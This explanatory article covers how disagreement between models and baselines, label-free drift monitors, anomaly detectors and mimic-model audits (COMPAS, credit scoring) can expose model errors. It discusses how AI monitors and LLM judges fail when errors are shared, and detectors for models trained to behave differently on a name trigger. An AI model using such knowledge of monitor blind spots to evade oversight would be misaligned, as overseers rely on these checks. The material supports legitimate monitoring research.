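When there are only two possible labels, the model and the scorecard disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. If both are wrong, they give the same label, and the case is a shared error. The disagreements therefore consist of the errors that only the model makes plus the errors that only the scorecard makes:

disagreement rate = (model error − shared error) + (baseline error − shared error)

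= model error + baseline error − 2 × shared error

The officer knows two of these four quantities, which is enough to bound the model's error rate. The scorecard makes 2,000 errors, and at most 1,200 of them can be among the disagreements. In the other 800 or more, the model gives the same wrong label, so its error rate is at least 8%. At most, the model could repeat all 2,000 of the scorecard's errors and also be wrong in all 1,200 disagreements, for a total of 3,200 errors, or 32%. In general, the model's error rate lies between the difference and the sum of the baseline's error rate and the disagreement rate, as long as the sum is no more than 100%.

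The table shows four possibilities that fit what the officer knows.

| Model's errors | Shared with the scorecard | Model's errors among the 1,200 flagged cases | Share of the model's errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 30% |
| 3,200 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 38% |

Suppose the second row is true and the model is wrong 10% of the time. In nearly all of the 1,200 flagged cases, the mistake is the scorecard's. An officer who reviews them all will find 100 of the model's errors, while a random sample of 1,200 applicants would contain about 120, so using the warning is slightly worse than choosing cases at random.

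If the model and the baseline made their errors independently, both would be wrong in 10% of 20%, or 2%, of cases, and they would disagree in 10 + 20 − 4 = 26%. The officer would have 2,600 cases to review, including 800 of the model's 1,000 errors. Almost a third of the flagged cases would be model errors, compared with a twelfth before, although each tool's accuracy is unchanged. The value of the warning therefore depends on how many errors the two share. With these error rates, flagged cases contain a higher proportion of model errors than a random sample as long as the two share fewer than 875 errors, so the 900 in the example is an extreme case.

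A low disagreement rate can mean that the model shares the scorecard's errors. If the model agreed with the scorecard on every applicant, it would be wrong for exactly 20% of them, which is the scorecard's error rate. If the two made errors independently, they would disagree on at least 20% of applicants, so a disagreement rate of 12% shows that they tend to be wrong about the same applicants.

The officer can narrow the range by checking whether the model or the scorecard was right in a random sample of the flagged cases. If the model was wrong in a twelfth of them, which is 1% of all applicants, its error rate is 20% − 12% + 2 × 1% = 10%. This calculation depends on an accurate error rate for the scorecard. If that rate has risen to 25% since the lender last measured it, the model's is 15%.

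Two models with the same accuracy can disagree on many individual cases. If two binary classifiers are each 65% accurate, the percentage of cases they disagree on equals 70% minus twice the percentage that both get wrong, so it can range from 0% to 70%. A court that replaced one risk score with another of equal accuracy could therefore change the labels of most defendants without changing the overall accuracy.

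### What logic alone can prove

The loan officer at least knows the scorecard's error rate. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) considers what can be inferred when nobody knows any of the correct answers. If two experts disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If they agree on everything, they could both be right every time, wrong every time, or anywhere in between.

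The disagreement rate between a model and its baseline can serve as a simple alarm. Whenever the two disagree, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. If a lender requires each to be wrong no more than 5% of the time, a disagreement rate of 12% proves that at least one fails this requirement. The lender can conclude this without knowing any loan outcomes or assuming anything about how often both are wrong together.

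*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the idea to tasks with several labels and a separate requirement for each. The method checks every possible mix of correct labels and raises an alarm if none would allow both graders to meet the requirements. The example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors each chose answer A, answer B or a tie. Each grader had to be right at least half the time on each label, and Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that at least one of them must have failed to meet this requirement.

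The published counts don't support that conclusion. If the benchmark's authors had chosen the correct label every time, GPT-4 would have been right on 3 of 4 cases where A was better, 10 of 18 where B was better and all 3 ties. Both the authors and GPT-4 would pass, so the alarm should not have gone off. The counts support only the weaker conclusion that at least one of them made five or more errors, since they disagreed on 9 of the 25 comparisons. A requirement of 90% overall accuracy would therefore have set off a valid alarm.

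When Corrada-Emmanuel compared the graders with the votes of other human experts, each grader was less than 50% accurate on one label. Logic alone could not have shown this, and the experts' votes may also be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a doubtful answer key as one more grader, because when a grader disagrees with the key, the error may be in the key.

A stronger assumption gives much stronger results. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use the same identity, written in terms of agreement, to work out error rates without any correct answers. If two tools with error rates e₁ and e₂ err independently, their shared error is e₁ × e₂, and the identity becomes

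1 − 2 × disagreement rate = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three tools give three of these equations, one for each pair, and there are only three unknown error rates. Suppose the lender adds a second readable rule, and the model, the scorecard and the new rule have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. With independent errors, the model and the scorecard disagree on 26% of applicants, the model and the new rule on 34%, and the scorecard and the new rule on 38%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the model,

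(1 − 2e)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so 1 − 2e = 0.8 and e = 10%, which is correct. The lender has to assume that all three tools are better than chance, but doesn't need to know how any of the loans turned out.

Now suppose the model and the scorecard share 900 errors, as before, so they disagree on only 12% of cases, while the new rule is still independent of both. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 12% for the scorecard and just below zero for the model. A model that is wrong 10% of the time appears perfect because the calculation treats every shared error as a sign of accuracy.

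If the tools' errors are not independent, there are always too few equations to solve for their error rates. Three tools have seven unknown rates (one for each tool, one for the errors each pair shares, and one for the errors all three share) but only four known agreement rates. Platanios and colleagues handle this by choosing the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the data allow. Their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on two real datasets. One dataset came from a system that sorts phrases into categories such as "city" using different kinds of evidence, including spelling (a name ending in "burgh") and nearby words ("mayor of"). Tools that use such different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes.

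When questions are logically connected, agreement between models can prove that they share an error. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in a later paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add constraints such as categories that exclude each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply a similar idea to pairs of language models. They ask each model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without doing the arithmetic. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are consistently wrong, and the check finds nothing. On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11%.

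### Programs written apart that fail together

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voting system takes the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed reducing testing by treating an output as correct whenever two versions both produced it. The calculations behind these methods assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

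Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two US universities. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 trial cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

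The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases. One program failed only 97 times, and a program written at the other university failed on 94 of those cases. By chance, they would be expected to share less than one failure.

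About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the findings. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements.

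Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs that failed contained the same geometry error. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

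Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and a majority can easily outvote it. Voting was less effective against the common misconception. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times.

### Shared errors among language models

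Language models often learn from similar text, which gives them another reason to fail together. On a multiple-choice test, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the identity changes a little:

disagreement rate = model error + baseline error − share where both are wrong − share where both give the same wrong answer

Comparing a model with a baseline misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models that are both wrong choose the same answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

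Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any reader. A mistake in the official answers would also make good models appear to be wrong together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of about 12,000 that all 37 models tested got wrong, sometimes with the same answer. Both explanations could contribute to this result, but they don't easily explain why Kim and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same company or with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities.

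Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right. In its simplest form, for two possible answers, the measure resembles Cohen's kappa, with independent errors as the baseline:

similarity = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected from independent errors

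In the loan example this is 1 − 12/26, or 0.54. A value of zero would mean the errors overlap no more than expected by chance. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. Across 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers.

A language model that judges other models without an official answer may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. In one test, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version with official answers (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues found that nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that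 when one model's answers served as the answer key, less accurate models usually appeared better than they were.

### Whether a simpler rule makes different mistakes

A simple rule such as a scorecard can make the same errors as a complex model such as a neural network, even though the two are very different. This can happen for several reasons, some of them unrelated to how either one works.

Some outcomes are impossible to foresee. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have spotless records and 50 of them later lose their jobs and default. Any sensible tool will label all 1,000 as safe, so a scorecard and a neural network will make the same 50 errors. A reviewer could not find a fault in either one by reading the files.

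Differences in difficulty also create shared errors. Suppose half the applicants are easy to label and half are hard. The model is wrong on 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, and the scorecard is wrong on 5% and 35%. Their overall error rates are still 10% and 20%. Even if the errors are independent within each half, the shared error is

½ × (0.02 × 0.05) + ½ × (0.18 × 0.35) = 3.2%

instead of 2%. The warning would catch 680 of the model's 1,000 errors, not 800. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes the difference as a covariance and points out that independence belongs to a pair of tools, so a baseline can be a good check on one model and a poor check on another.

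A simple rule and a complex model can learn the same mistake from the same labels. If loan officers wrongly recorded some late payments as defaults, mostly in one town, both tools may overestimate the risk of lending to people from that town. They will then agree about a new applicant from there, and the lender's records may appear to confirm their prediction.

Gorbett and colleagues provide some evidence on simple tools trained on the same labels. They asked 15 open language models whether various claims were true and trained linear probes to read the answer from each model's activations. Some probes used the difference in means, and others used logistic regression. The researchers then took pairs of models and counted how often both accepted the same false claim.

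This happened for 13.3% of false claims with the models' own answers and 9.1% with the difference-in-means probes. The improvement came almost entirely from the probes' greater accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.25 for the models' answers and 0.28 for these probes. Logistic regression probes had a clearly higher correlation than the models' answers. Training the two probes in a pair on separate halves of the data reduced the correlation by only 0.04 for logistic regression and not at all for difference-in-means, so using the same training examples was not the main cause of the correlation.

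On average, disagreement between two probes exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, compared with 10% in the loan example. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for the difference-in-means probes, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These experiments compared simple probes with one another, not a readable rule with an opaque model, so they don't establish how well a scorecard would expose such a model's errors. They do show that being linear doesn't guarantee that a method's errors are independent.

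A simple baseline can be a more useful check on a model when the two work differently enough. In Xu and Gao's study of failed AI agents, GPT-4.1 tied with a classifier that saw one step at a time. The classifier was right on 46 (57%) of the 81 failures that GPT-4.1 misjudged. Both were wrong on the other 35, slightly fewer than the 40 expected if their errors were independent. GPT-4.1 read whole runs and had not been trained on the benchmark's labels, which may be why its errors were so different.

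Ghanem argues, without measurements, that fixed checks such as program analysers and formal proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. The lender could use a similar check: a program that recalculates each applicant's debt ratio from bank statements. Because the program doesn't learn from past defaults, biased labels can't affect it. It would detect a wrong ratio but wouldn't show whether the applicant will repay.

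### Watching for a change in disagreement

Even if the lender can't tell how many errors the two tools share, a change in the disagreement rate might be a sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose the rate is normally 12%. In a batch of 1,000 new applicants, random variation would usually leave it between 10% and 14%, so a jump to 20% would be worth investigating. The cause could be the model, the scorecard or a new kind of applicant.

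A steady disagreement rate is less informative. Suppose a recession raises the model's error rate from 10% to 15% and the scorecard's from 20% to 25%, and both fail on the same additional 5% of applicants. The share of applicants that both get wrong rises from 9% to 14%, but the disagreement rate is 15% + 25% − 2 × 14% = 12%, the same as before.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, developed a more formal monitor called D3M. It compares the model with alternative versions of itself that also fit the training data, rather than with a simple baseline. These versions should mostly agree on familiar cases, where the training data leave little doubt about the answer, and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

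The final layer of the network produces a range of plausible outputs for each case, not just one. Before deployment, D3M takes many random batches of familiar cases that the model did not train on. For each batch, it draws several alternative sets of labels from the plausible outputs, compares each set with the model's usual labels, and records the highest rate of disagreement. These rates show how much disagreement is normal. After deployment, D3M makes the same calculation for each new batch and raises an alert if the result is unusually high, for example in the top 5% of the earlier results. A 5% cutoff limits false alarms to about 5% of batches as long as the cases stay familiar.

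The table shows how often D3M and a rival method, Detectron, raised an alert when the model's accuracy really had fallen.

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M isn't clearly more sensitive than Detectron. Its results on heart disease varied widely from run to run, and the averages include only runs in which false alarms stayed within the limit. Its main practical advantage is that it doesn't need the training data after deployment, which matters to a hospital that can't share patient records.

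Nguyen and colleagues also tried D3M on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. The mix of patients changed over several years, but the model's accuracy barely fell. D3M correctly stayed quiet, while methods that only measure changes in the patient mix raised many alerts. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included people over 85. Accuracy fell, and D3M raised more alerts as the share of older patients grew.

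D3M's guarantee covers changes in the kinds of cases that arrive, but not changes in their outcomes. If the same sorts of people apply for loans during a recession but more of them default, every plausible version of the model will give the same labels as before. D3M therefore gets no signal of the change, and the problem will show up only in the loan outcomes.

### Looking for unusual activity inside the model

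An opaque model might also go wrong in a way that doesn't show up in its answers. Anomaly detectors look for this by comparing the model's internal activity with its activity on cases that people trust. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on two language models. They had trained each model to answer correctly when a question came with a name from one group, like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another group, like "Bob".

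The detectors learned what was normal from a trusted set of easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on harder questions with new names from both groups. One detector measured how far the model's activations were from their average on the trusted questions, relative to how much they normally vary. Earlier versions of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Adding more names made most tasks harder, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from this shortcut.

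On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect on both models. The results on other subjects were mixed, as these average AUROCs across detectors show:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors really did fail on Llama for populations and sentiment, because the model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. On some other tasks it had not learned to, so there was little for a detector to find. The population test was unusually hard, since the correct answer was always "true" in the trusted Alice questions and never "true" in the Alice test questions, but detectors still worked on Mistral under the same change.

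Using several detectors wouldn't necessarily help, because they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The results of two that used activations in different ways had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer correlated less with these, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve performance.

The detectors worked about as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, so they could sometimes flag bad reasoning before it produced an error, which is an advantage over comparing answers.

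Gorbett and colleagues used internal activity to find errors among claims that two probes both accepted. They trained a detector on examples of shared errors and used it to rank the accepted claims by suspicion. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the claims in the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. But a detector given only one model's activations did just as well as one given both models' activations, and an ordinary probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than either. On kinds of questions missing from its training data, the detector's AUROC fell from about 0.82 to between 0.64 and 0.66.

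## Comparing whole models with a transparent reference

The loan officer might find, by reviewing single cases, that the opaque model was wrong about one young applicant, but would have a much harder time finding that it is too harsh on young applicants in general. An auditor can look for such patterns by comparing the whole model with a transparent one, sometimes with no access to the opaque model beyond a record of its past scores.

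### Two models of the same form

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a method for auditors who have each person's risk score, a record of what later happened to that person, and some of the facts that may have been used to compute the score. The auditor trains two transparent models on these records, a mimic model that predicts the opaque model's scores and an outcome model that predicts what happened. If the two models treat a feature differently, the opaque model may be giving it too much or too little weight.

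Both models have the same additive form:

prediction = constant + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h is a curve that gives the amount one feature adds to the predicted risk or subtracts from it. Some versions also have terms for pairs of features. Tan and colleagues chose this form because an auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's, whereas there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. The method has four steps:

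1. Calibrate the scores, so that a given increase in the score means the same increase in risk (measured in log-odds) anywhere on the scale. Chicago's police, for example, had a risk score for which the actual risk was nearly flat below 350 and then rose sharply. COMPAS scores didn't need this correction.
2. Train the mimic model and the outcome model on the same people and the same features.
3. For each feature, subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic model's.
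4. Calculate a confidence interval for each difference.

Suppose that two late payments add 0.9 to the log-odds of default in the mimic model and 0.4 in the outcome model. The lender's model then seems to overrate this warning sign by 0.5. To see whether the difference could be noise, Tan and colleagues retrain both models on many random subsets of the data and measure how much the curves vary. The 95% interval is

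difference ± 1.96 × √(mimic variance + outcome variance − 2 × covariance)

If the standard errors are 0.15 and 0.20 and the covariance is 0.01, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.90, so the difference is probably real. Training both models on the same people narrows the interval, because an unusual sample tends to shift both curves in the same direction. Each interval covers only one point on a curve, though, so an auditor who checks a hundred points may find a few false differences.

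### Tests with known answers

Tan and colleagues first tried the mimic model on scores whose formula they knew. Other researchers had proposed a simple score for the chance that someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if a suspicious object was the main reason for the stop, 1 point for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in clothing. Tan and colleagues used it to score 126,457 stops from 2012, then trained a mimic model with 40 features. The mimic recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of 0. This was an easy test because the formula is itself a sum and all its inputs were in the data.

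The Chicago police score was a harder case because its formula was unknown. It estimates the chance that a person will be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The city's data has 16 features, and the police say that the score uses eight of them. Only those eight were important in the mimic model, although it had access to all 16. The other eight, which include race and sex, helped the outcome model, so the police had apparently left out some predictive information.

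### Differences between COMPAS and the outcomes

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, using the Broward County data.

| Feature | COMPAS mimic compared with the outcome model |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Similar over most of the range |
| Age 20 to 70 | Similar |
| Age 18 and 19 | Lower risk |
| Age over 70 | Different |
| Race | Higher risk for African Americans, lower for white defendants |
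| Gender | Higher risk for women, lower for men |

The difference for 18- and 19-year-olds is striking because the outcome model gives them the highest risk of any age group. The race result should be interpreted carefully because the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination against African Americans. It also doesn't show that COMPAS uses race as an input. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model race and gender because a score can differ between groups even if it uses only other facts correlated with group membership.

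They suggest four possible explanations for differences like these:

- There may be too little data. Only 3% of the people in the dataset were aged 18 to 20, 0.5% were over 70, and 19% were women.
- The opaque model may be simpler or more complex than the outcome model. In the Broward data, the effect of being very young depended strongly on gender, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. If COMPAS can't represent such combinations, it might compensate by giving all very young defendants a lower score.
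- The developers may have kept the model simple on purpose for extreme values, such as ages over 70, where outcomes are hard to estimate.
- The opaque model may use features that the auditor doesn't have.

Further tests are needed to tell these explanations apart, but the method can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. At Lending Club, an online lender, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans made in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The mimic model showed a much smaller effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its score.

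### Testing for missing features

The fourth explanation is partly testable. Suppose a lender's model uses job security, which is missing from the auditor's data. Someone about to lose a job will get a higher risk score than the mimic model predicts, and will also be more likely to default than the outcome model predicts. Both models will therefore tend to make large errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues measure the correlation between the two models' errors and treat a positive correlation as a sign that an important feature is missing.

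For COMPAS, the 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores, the intervals included zero or came very close. A correlation of about 0.1 is weak, and it could also arise if both models were too rigid to fit the same people. But random forests, which are more flexible, did not mimic COMPAS any better. Every kind of mimic had a typical error of at least 2 points on the ten-point scale. If all ten scores were equally common, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.9. The best mimic would then explain only about half the variation in scores, far less than GPT-6 Astra's mimics did in the stroke audit. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The mimics probably did poorly because the data lacked features that COMPAS uses.

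The test can detect a missing feature only if the feature affects the scores and also helps to predict outcomes. If a lender's model penalised applicants for something unrelated to repayment, the outcome model would predict outcomes just as well without that feature, and the two sets of errors would not be correlated. An auditor would particularly want to know about such a feature.

### Reconstructing COMPAS from its lowest scores

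Missing features can also distort the curves for the features the auditor has. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) make this criticism of the COMPAS audit in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. If younger defendants tend to give different answers to survey questions missing from the data, the mimic model's age curve will include part of the effect of those answers.

They therefore tried to isolate the effect of age. The company's guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three subscales that cover violence, noncompliance, and work and education. Only the two age terms reduce the score, so among people of the same age, the lowest score should belong to someone who was first arrested at that age and has no points on any subscale. The lowest scores at each age should show the effect of age, even if most people's survey answers are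 unknown.

If the guide's formula were exact, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found a curve, which they approximated with four straight pieces:

| Age | Change in violence score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Under 22 | −0.205 |
| 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Over 48 | −0.026 |

A straight-line reference can create a difference between groups that isn't in the model. In the fitted curve, age contributes −2.29 to the score at 20, −3.75 at 40 and −4.43 at 60. Suppose half the people in group A are 20 and half are 60, everyone in group B is 40, and the score depends only on age. An analyst fits a regression with a straight-line age effect and a group effect. The line for group A passes through −3.36 at age 40, so matching group B requires a group effect of about −0.4. The regression fits every score perfectly and suggests that the model favours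 group B, although the model has no information about groups.

Rudin and colleagues think something similar happened when ProPublica, a US news organisation, analysed COMPAS. ProPublica reported that African Americans received higher scores even after adjusting for age, sex and criminal history. But it adjusted for age using three broad bands, treating everyone in a band as having the same age effect. The part of the COMPAS violence score that depends on age falls by about 0.8 between ages 18 and 22 alone. If African American defendants are younger on average within a band, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race.

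To test this, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. For the general score, a linear model had a typical error of 0.573 without race and 0.562 with it. Adding race improved more flexible models by similarly small amounts. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

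The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because average error is not very sensitive to differences between groups. If two groups of equal size differed by 0.22 points and were otherwise alike, leaving out group membership would raise the error from 0.562 to 0.573, just as in the linear model. That difference is as large as the effect of about four years of age on the general score for someone under 33. The analysis undermines ProPublica's regression but does not rule out a modest race difference.

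The reconstruction also depends on finding people with the lowest possible score on every subscale at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could only partly check this because they lacked the data on work, education and drug use. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they quote the company's reply that the guide's formula was an informal description and left out transformations of the variables. They take this as a sign that the effect of age may indeed be curved, and point out that anyone who read the guide could have made the same mistake. The company also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the link between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer, so their earlier finding of a weak link may have come partly from counting charges.

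### The largest departure from a trusted model

Curves fitted to thousands of people describe typical behaviour, but a model can follow them closely and still give an absurd answer to a rare case. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose searching for the worst case directly. The auditor chooses a reference model that people already regard as safe, such as an established credit score or a small decision tree that experts have checked. The maximum deviation is then

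the largest value of D(model's output, reference's output) over all inputs in a set C

D measures how far apart the two outputs are, for example the difference between two predicted probabilities. C should contain every input the model might receive, including very unlikely ones, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

The search is easy if both models are decision trees. Each tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one answer per region, so an auditor only has to compare the answers wherever two regions overlap. For trees with 8 and 10 regions, that means 80 comparisons at most.

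An auditor can also calculate how far an additive model deviates from the reference. Suppose the reference is a tree that gives a 30% risk of default to every applicant with a debt ratio below 40%. In the lender's new model, the log-odds for these applicants start at −1, late payments add between −1 and 2, and the age of accounts adds between −0.5 and 1. The total can therefore range from −2.5, which is a risk of 8%, to 2, which is a risk of 88%. The maximum deviation for this group is 58 percentage points, which occurs when an applicant has the worst values on both features. The auditor repeats this calculation for each region of the tree.

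Random forests and other models that combine many trees have too many overlaps to check every one, but a search can find upper and lower limits for the maximum deviation. Wei and colleagues left neural networks to future work. General search methods can look for large deviations in any model, but they need far more queries when the model's outputs can change abruptly.

A mimic model might seem to offer a way round this, because it is easy to compare with the reference. The relevant inequality is

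maximum deviation of model from reference ≤ maximum deviation of model from mimic + maximum deviation of mimic from reference

The last term is easy to calculate for an additive mimic and a tree. But the term before it requires a limit on the mimic's largest error, and training normally reduces only its average error. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees such a limit.

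They tried the approach on US mortgage applications, with an eight-region decision tree as the reference and an additive model as the proposed replacement. The additive model's estimated chance of approval was furthest above the tree's for applicants whose debt payments took up more than 52% of their income. The tree gave them a low chance, but the additive model's estimate rose a lot if they had asked for preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's estimate. The additive model's estimate was furthest below the tree's in a region where the tree gave everyone a 65% chance. The additive model gave much lower chances to applicants in that region with low incomes and loans larger than the value of the property, which seems more sensible than the tree's single figure.

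In another dataset, for predicting who has a high income, the search revealed a strange dip between $1,598 and $1,759 in an additive model's curve for investment losses. The dip was probably an accident of the training data.

The maximum deviation depends heavily on the set C. For the additive models, it was larger when C included cases near the test data than when C contained only the test data. But a larger set may include impossible people, such as a man recorded as someone's wife, and so make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer could also choose a reference that hides the model's faults, and even one chosen in good faith won't reveal an error that it shares with the model. The maximum also doesn't show how often large deviations occur.

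### Simple models or simple summaries

A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by allowing only models that people can read in full. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares this policy with one that allows complex models but regulates a simple summary of them. An earlier version of the paper describes the underlying problem as a "complexity–oversight trade-off", in which a simple rule predicts less accurately but a complex model gives a self-interested lender more room to distort its predictions without being caught.

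The summary is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. The regulator sets the coefficients, and the lender controls everything the summary leaves out. Suppose they disagree only about home-equity credit lines, which might be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. If the summary covers these credit lines, the regulator can correct how the lender treats them without changing the rest of the model. The disagreement remains if the summary covers only past defaults.

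Blattner and colleagues prove that, when the regulator and the lender want different predictions for the same applicants, the regulator does better with a complex model and a summary if

error in summarising their disagreement < error in summarising the regulator's ideal model

Errors here are average squared errors. A few variables may describe a narrow disagreement well even when they describe credit risk badly, in which case the summary is the better policy. If a short formula captures nearly everything the regulator wants, the right-hand side is close to zero and a simple model is better.

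They tested the two policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 variables and the simple models used five. In one test, the regulator wanted to reduce the gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants. A general summary used the five variables that best predicted repayment, while a targeted one used the five that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority.

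| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, unregulated | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model with general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model with targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted summary, the complex model had a smaller gap than either simple model and a skill score of 0.10 against the simple model the regulator preferred.

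In a second test, the regulator cared only about predictions in a recession. The researchers assumed that a group of recently rejected applicants would all default in a recession and all repay in good times. Again, the complex model with a targeted summary was better for both the lender and the regulator than the regulator's preferred simple model. But it was not better for the lender than a simple model of the lender's own choosing. If the recession counts for 20%, as the researchers assumed it did for the lender, the average error is 0.131 for the complex model and 0.123 for the lender's simple model.

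Blattner and colleagues argue that a regulator has reason to examine the model rather than just penalise bad results. A wave of defaults could come from reckless lending or from an unexpected recession, and the results alone may not show which. Fear of a penalty could also lead honest lenders to reject too many people.

The case for summaries relies on generous assumptions. In the credit tests, the researchers trained the regulator's ideal complex model on the same data and used it to set the summary's coefficients. A real regulator may not have the data or skill to do this. A targeted summary also works only if the regulator already knows what its disagreement with the lender is, whereas Tan and colleagues' comparison can reveal an unexpected problem. And because the summary describes the model's average behaviour, it may miss the rare applicants that a search for the maximum deviation would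 find.

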